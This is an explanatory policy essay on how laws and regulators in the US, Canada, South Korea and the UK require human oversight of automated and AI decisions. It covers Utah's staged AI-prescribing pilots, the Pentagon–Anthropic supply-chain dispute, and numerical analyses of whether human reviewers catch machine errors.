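The health insurance laws require human judgment where a mistake does most harm to the patient. An insurer can let software approve a treatment immediately, but only a qualified person can refuse one. This costs less than reviewing everything and avoids delaying care that the software would approve. It doesn't ensure that the review is careful. In 2023, before these laws, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal in one automated process. Cigna disputed the reporting. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment should rule out such a practice, but a patient would need the insurer's records to prove that it had happened.

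Colorado has moved away from regulating systems as a whole. Its new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that its 2024 law would have imposed, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement for impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. Organisations will instead have to notify people, explain decisions, allow corrections and provide meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

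The new law is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains. A loan officer's involvement therefore wouldn't automatically take Marta's case outside the law. But duties triggered by individual decisions are poorly suited to revealing bias across thousands of decisions, which impact assessments might have caught.

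The start date of Colorado's new AI law isn't certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, provided the state's attorney general has finished the necessary rules. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Canada and South Korea

A Canadian directive ties human involvement to the stakes of a decision. Before a federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where effects are easier to reverse, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where effects are lasting or irreversible. Departments can therefore concentrate their reviewers on the decisions that could do the most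 damage. However, departments assess their own systems, and the person responsible for the final decision may still just approve what the software recommends. The directive also doesn't apply to banks or other private companies.

South Korea, like the EU, has separate laws for overseeing AI and for contesting its decisions. The AI Basic Act classes hiring and loan screening as high-impact uses, and requires companies to arrange human supervision and plan how they will explain results. These oversight duties took effect almost two years before the EU's will. Under the country's privacy law, people can ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and in some cases refuse one that significantly affects their rights or duties. Like Article 22, this right to refuse applies only if the decision is fully automated.

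### Human judgment over force

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and the department must test whether they work as intended in realistic conditions. The word "appropriate" allows for a missile defence system that has only seconds to respond, but it also leaves the department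 to decide how much judgment is enough.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

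Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

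The government has a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't control how a state defends itself. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives, and a commander needs to know that a system won't stop working during an operation because its maker objects. A supplier's limits also stop protecting people once a competitor sells the same capability without them.

Anthropic also has a good argument. A provider knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and people who think letting it choose targets would be wrong have a reason not to supply it for that use. The Pentagon's own limits are also easier to change than a contract, because Directive 3000.09 is internal policy that the department can rewrite.

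The California court considered whether the government had punished a company for speaking, and the appeals court considered whether the company posed a security risk. Neither decided whether the government or the company should set the ethical limits. Even if a state is entitled to reject a supplier's conditions, it may be wrong to want a weapon without them.

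## Which further government policies are proposed, and would they work?

Governments could require agencies to prove that human oversight works before relying on it, or they could rely on it less. Most of the proposals have little direct evidence behind them. Compulsory tests of whether reviewers catch errors look the most promising, because they would measure an ability that current laws mostly assume reviewers have.

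### What 41 policies expect of people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that people have discretion to depart from the machine's advice. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that reviewers can override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

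Green argues that these policies assume an ability most people don't have. In London, police checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people the tool recommends releasing. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Detaining more people isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may care more about public safety than the tool's designers did. Treating defendants with equal scores differently because of race is much harder to defend. Green also mentions contrary evidence from Allegheny County, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This fits the wider finding that reviewers help when they are better at the task than the machine.

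Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes people feel safe about adopting a faulty system. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and in that case the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

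The promise also moves blame from leaders to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

### The main proposals

The table compares seven proposals by the same five tests.

| Proposal | Evidence | Cost | Speed | Protection for the person affected | Ease of empty compliance |
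|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies justify each system, then seek public approval | Little for the whole process | Experiments and hearings for each system | Slow to start | Can stop a bad system before it harms anyone | Moderate, since agencies can write flattering reports |
| Institutions that distrust their overseers | Little for the whole package | More reviewers | Slower decisions | Includes a right to go to court | Moderate |
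| Compulsory tests of overseers | Strong on the problem, little on the remedy | Some staff time | Days or weeks | Indirect | Low if a regulator runs the tests |
| Prior approval by a regulator | Mostly testimony | A new regulator and paperwork | Delays good and bad systems | Can stop a bad system before it harms anyone | High if the regulator checks only documents |
| Oversight that loosens with experience | Can reveal common errors but not rare ones | Falls over time | Fast | Strong for the first people, weaker afterwards | High if the samples are small |
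| Accountability in place of routine review | Indirect | Low | Fast | Depends on finding and reopening bad decisions | High if penalties never come |
| Decisions reserved for people | Rests mainly on moral argument | High | Slow | A hearing, but also a risk of prejudice | High if the person copies the machine |

### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would require an agency to publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, public tests.

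If people will be working with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the two work well together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and can reveal obvious problems, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. A council that wanted to use a fraud score would have to show that officers decide better with it than without it, not just that the score is accurate. After adopting the score, the council would keep monitoring how officers used it, for example by checking overrides for racial differences.

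The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and explains how it dealt with them.

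This process might have exposed the Polish employment ministry's hidden quota. But public approval doesn't guarantee fair treatment of an unpopular group. In the Netherlands, public anger about benefit fraud encouraged the tax authority to treat parents harshly, so voters might well have approved the risk model.

The laboratory experiments could also mislead, because staff who follow a score closely in a two-hour test may ignore it at work, as caseworkers did in Douglas County. Small councils would struggle to pay for the experiments, though councils that buy the same software could share the first ones and pay only for a check with their own staff. The proposal covers only government agencies, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

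### Institutions built on distrust

Johann Laux's 2024 paper on "institutionalised distrust" also looks beyond the individual reviewer. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Laux holds that the competence, information, incentives and capacity of the surrounding institution determine whether oversight is real or merely ceremonial.

One of Laux's safeguards is to share decisions among several overseers. Whether this helps depends on how the organisation combines their opinions. In the earlier example, the machine gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and each reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct decisions. Suppose two reviewers see each claim and make their mistakes independently.

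- If either can overturn the machine, together they remove 320 errors but add 561, for a total of 741.
- If both must agree to overturn it, they remove only 80 errors but add about 9, for a total of 429.

One reviewer would have raised the total to 585, so adding a second can turn a harmful check into a useful one. But requiring both to agree leaves 84% of the machine's errors in place. It also makes it harder to show mercy, because an officer who sees that a claimant has fled a violent partner must persuade a colleague. Reviewers who look at the same screen will also often make the same mistake, in which case the second helps less than these figures suggest.

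Laux also proposes rotating overseers. This makes it harder for them to get too comfortable with a system or its managers, but it moves them on just as they learn where the system fails. A court challenge protects individuals most directly, if they know a machine was involved and can afford to sue.

### Compulsory tests of overseers

None of the policies in Green's survey required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. A government could make such tests compulsory. Reviewers would work through cases with known answers, some with planted errors, and pass only if they removed more errors than they added. If a machine is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers overturn 3% of its correct outputs, they would have to catch more than 57% of its errors to pass.

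The test would need many correct outputs as well as errors. Suppose reviewers overturn 6 of 200 correct outputs. Their true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. At 1%, they would pass by catching 19% of errors, but at 6% they would fail even if they caught them all. If they overturn 60 of 2,000, the plausible range narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%, and the share of errors they must catch to pass narrows to between 44% and 72%. At six minutes each, 2,000 reviews take 200 hours, or about half a day for a team of 67.

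The test is cheap compared with paying for human review that makes decisions worse. An agency that failed it could retrain its reviewers, give them more time or stop using the system. It could also admit that its decisions are automated and give people the rights that apply to automated decisions.

An agency could cheat by giving the test to its best staff and allowing them extra time. A regulator could prevent this by choosing reviewers at random and mixing the test cases into their ordinary workload, so that they do not know which cases are tests.

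Tests work best for factual errors, but they could also include claims with an accurate score and an unusual reason for mercy. A panel of experienced officers and claimants' representatives would have to agree on the right answers beforehand. The regulator would leave out any case on which they disagreed, so the test would not cover the hardest ethical questions. Plenty of evidence shows that overseers miss errors, but there is little on whether a compulsory test would help them catch more.

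### The UK committee's proposals

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of the UK Parliament, published its report on AI in September 2026 after more than a year of work. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), the report makes 20 recommendations, including a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions and a new law that would impose stricter duties on riskier systems.

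In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes that systems posing a high risk to human rights should need approval before use. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for such risks, and organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that can significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would enforce the rules. The committee also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, and says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't meaningful involvement.

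Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department but writing personally, explains that the committee expects a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on this view, and the practical power to do so in the time available.

The committee's proposal to spread duties along the supply chain would address a weakness in British law, which mostly applies when an organisation uses AI. The committee found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that buy their systems, even though these buyers are often less able to spot a fault. If a council uses a fraud score that the provider knows is unreliable for people who have recently moved, requiring the provider to look for such problems and act on them would help more than making the council's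 officers more careful.

Prior approval is harder to judge, because it delays good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose a good benefits system would prevent 200 wrongful refusals a month. If approval takes six months, the delay allows 1,200 wrongful refusals. If a bad system would add 200 a month and run for a year before anyone stopped it, blocking it prevents 2,400. On these figures, even if the regulator never confuses the two, approval does more good than harm only if more than one system in three is bad. If approval takes two months, that threshold falls to one in seven.

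These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of systems are bad. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, which is good evidence that people are worried and that the law has gaps, but not of how well a regulator would identify bad systems. A regulator that checked only whether a system had a human reviewer would approve many systems whose reviewers routinely accept the machine's decisions, so prior approval would work much better if it included a test of the reviewers.

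Disclosure would cost less and help people sooner, since a claimant who doesn't know that a machine was involved can't challenge its role.

The government had until 14 November 2026 to respond. In *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published by the campaign group Open Rights Group on 1 December, organisations and experts complained to the prime minister that no response had appeared. The previous prime minister's government had said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it never introduced a dedicated AI bill.

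### Oversight that loosens with experience

Utah lets companies reduce human review as their AI builds up a track record. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

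The number of cases the physician checks limits what each stage can reveal. If the AI's error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* checked cases include at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. The table assumes one prescription per patient, a physician who recognises every error, and a hypothetical weekly sample of 20 cases.

| Stage | Cases checked | Chance of seeing an error if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
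|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | Over 99% | 98% | 33% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |

The first stage would almost certainly reveal an AI that is wrong one time in 20. But if the AI is wrong one time in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 prescriptions will contain no errors. A clean record after 100 patients is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and a clean record after 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%.

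Rare errors could escape all three stages. If one prescription in 1,000 is wrong, a weekly sample of 20 would take 50 weeks on average to include a wrong one, and the pilot lasts 12 months, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Physicians also miss some of the errors they review. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and physicians catch only 40% of the errors, their chance of noticing at least one in the first stage falls from 63% to 33%.

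A sample of fixed size also becomes less useful as the service grows. If the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a week, a sample of 20 contains only one in every 100 errors. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, avoids this problem. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. That sample contains about one in every ten errors, however large the service becomes.

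Some doctors and campaigners oppose this kind of scheme. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*), in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In May, Public Citizen objected that staged designs make human review occasional instead of continuous (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

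The objection is weaker for acne than for most conditions, because a wrong cream usually does little harm before someone notices. Requiring a physician for every prescription would also raise the price of a service that starts at $4.99 a month. The state's agreement with Nolla suspends certain rules for the company, but after review loosens, a patient who suffers physical harm can still use any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

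The number of checks should depend on how bad an undetected error would be. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream but not for a drug that can stop someone's heart. A clean record is also weak evidence about a model that has changed since, so a sensible scheme would return to full review after any major update. The heart-sound experiment showed that physicians may not notice on their own that an AI has got worse.

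### Accountability instead of routine review

Some regulators doubt that keeping a person in every decision is the right aim. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026).

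There is a good case for having reviewers check a sample of decisions and hear complaints, instead of checking every decision, when the machine is accurate and mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a bank's software makes 4,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If reviewers checked every decision, caught 40% of the errors and overturned 3% of the correct decisions, they would fix 16 errors a day and add about 119. At six minutes per decision, the bank would need 67 reviewers. If it kept ten of them to check a daily sample of 600 decisions, the other 57 could spend an hour on each of 342 complaints a day. The bank would make fewer mistakes, and people who complained would get a proper hearing.

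The agency using Michigan's MIDAS system failed to monitor it and correct it quickly, which was at least as serious as the lack of case-by-case review. Of the accusations the system made without human review, 93% were wrong, so properly checking even ten of them would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

People who never complain are harder to help. A law that dropped routine review would need to make organisations look for them. For example, if a bank's sample of decisions showed that its software misjudged people who had recently moved, the bank would have to reopen every refusal in that group and tell the people concerned.

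Accountability also has to come soon enough to affect what managers do. In the Robodebt case, the corruption findings came 11 years after Cabinet approval. A manager who expects consequences that late, if ever, has little reason to delay a profitable system. Naming one responsible executive would help only if that person could change or stop the software. Otherwise the executive would replace the reviewer as the person blamed for failures they could not prevent.

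Correcting a mistake quickly helps much less when the harm can't be undone. A bank can refund an overcharged customer with interest, but an agency that wrongly takes a child into care can't give the family back the months they lost.

### Decisions reserved for people

A different objection is that some decisions should be made by a human, however accurate the machine is. Green cites Binns's argument that treating people justly as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites work by Huq suggesting that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, so the question is which decisions to reserve for humans.

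Green's answer depends on how much discretion a decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm could make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion, such as calculating a pension from a record of contributions. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, only people should decide. In all other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only as far as research showed that it improved their decisions.

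This is harder to apply to today's language models than to the rule-bound algorithms Green had in mind in 2022. But the case for having a human decide can also rest on what people owe each other. Someone about to lose their child, for example, may be owed a decision from a person who understands what that loss means and can be held responsible for the decision. Experiments on accuracy can't refute this view, but people who care more about getting the right result can reasonably reject it.

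Even supporters of reserving some decisions for people have to keep the list short, because giving half an hour to each of 4,000 cases a day would take more than 330 people working six hours each. Human discretion also leaves room for prejudice, as with the judges who treated Black defendants more harshly, so an agency would still need to monitor the outcomes of reserved decisions and let people appeal.

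If a law required only a human signature, officials could easily comply without using any judgment. To properly reserve a decision for a human, the law could require the official to hear from the person affected and give their own reasons for the decision. It could also prevent the official from seeing the machine's recommendation, as DWP does with its fraud probability. The official would lose any useful information in the recommendation, but that loss is easier to justify when the human is there for reasons other than accuracy.
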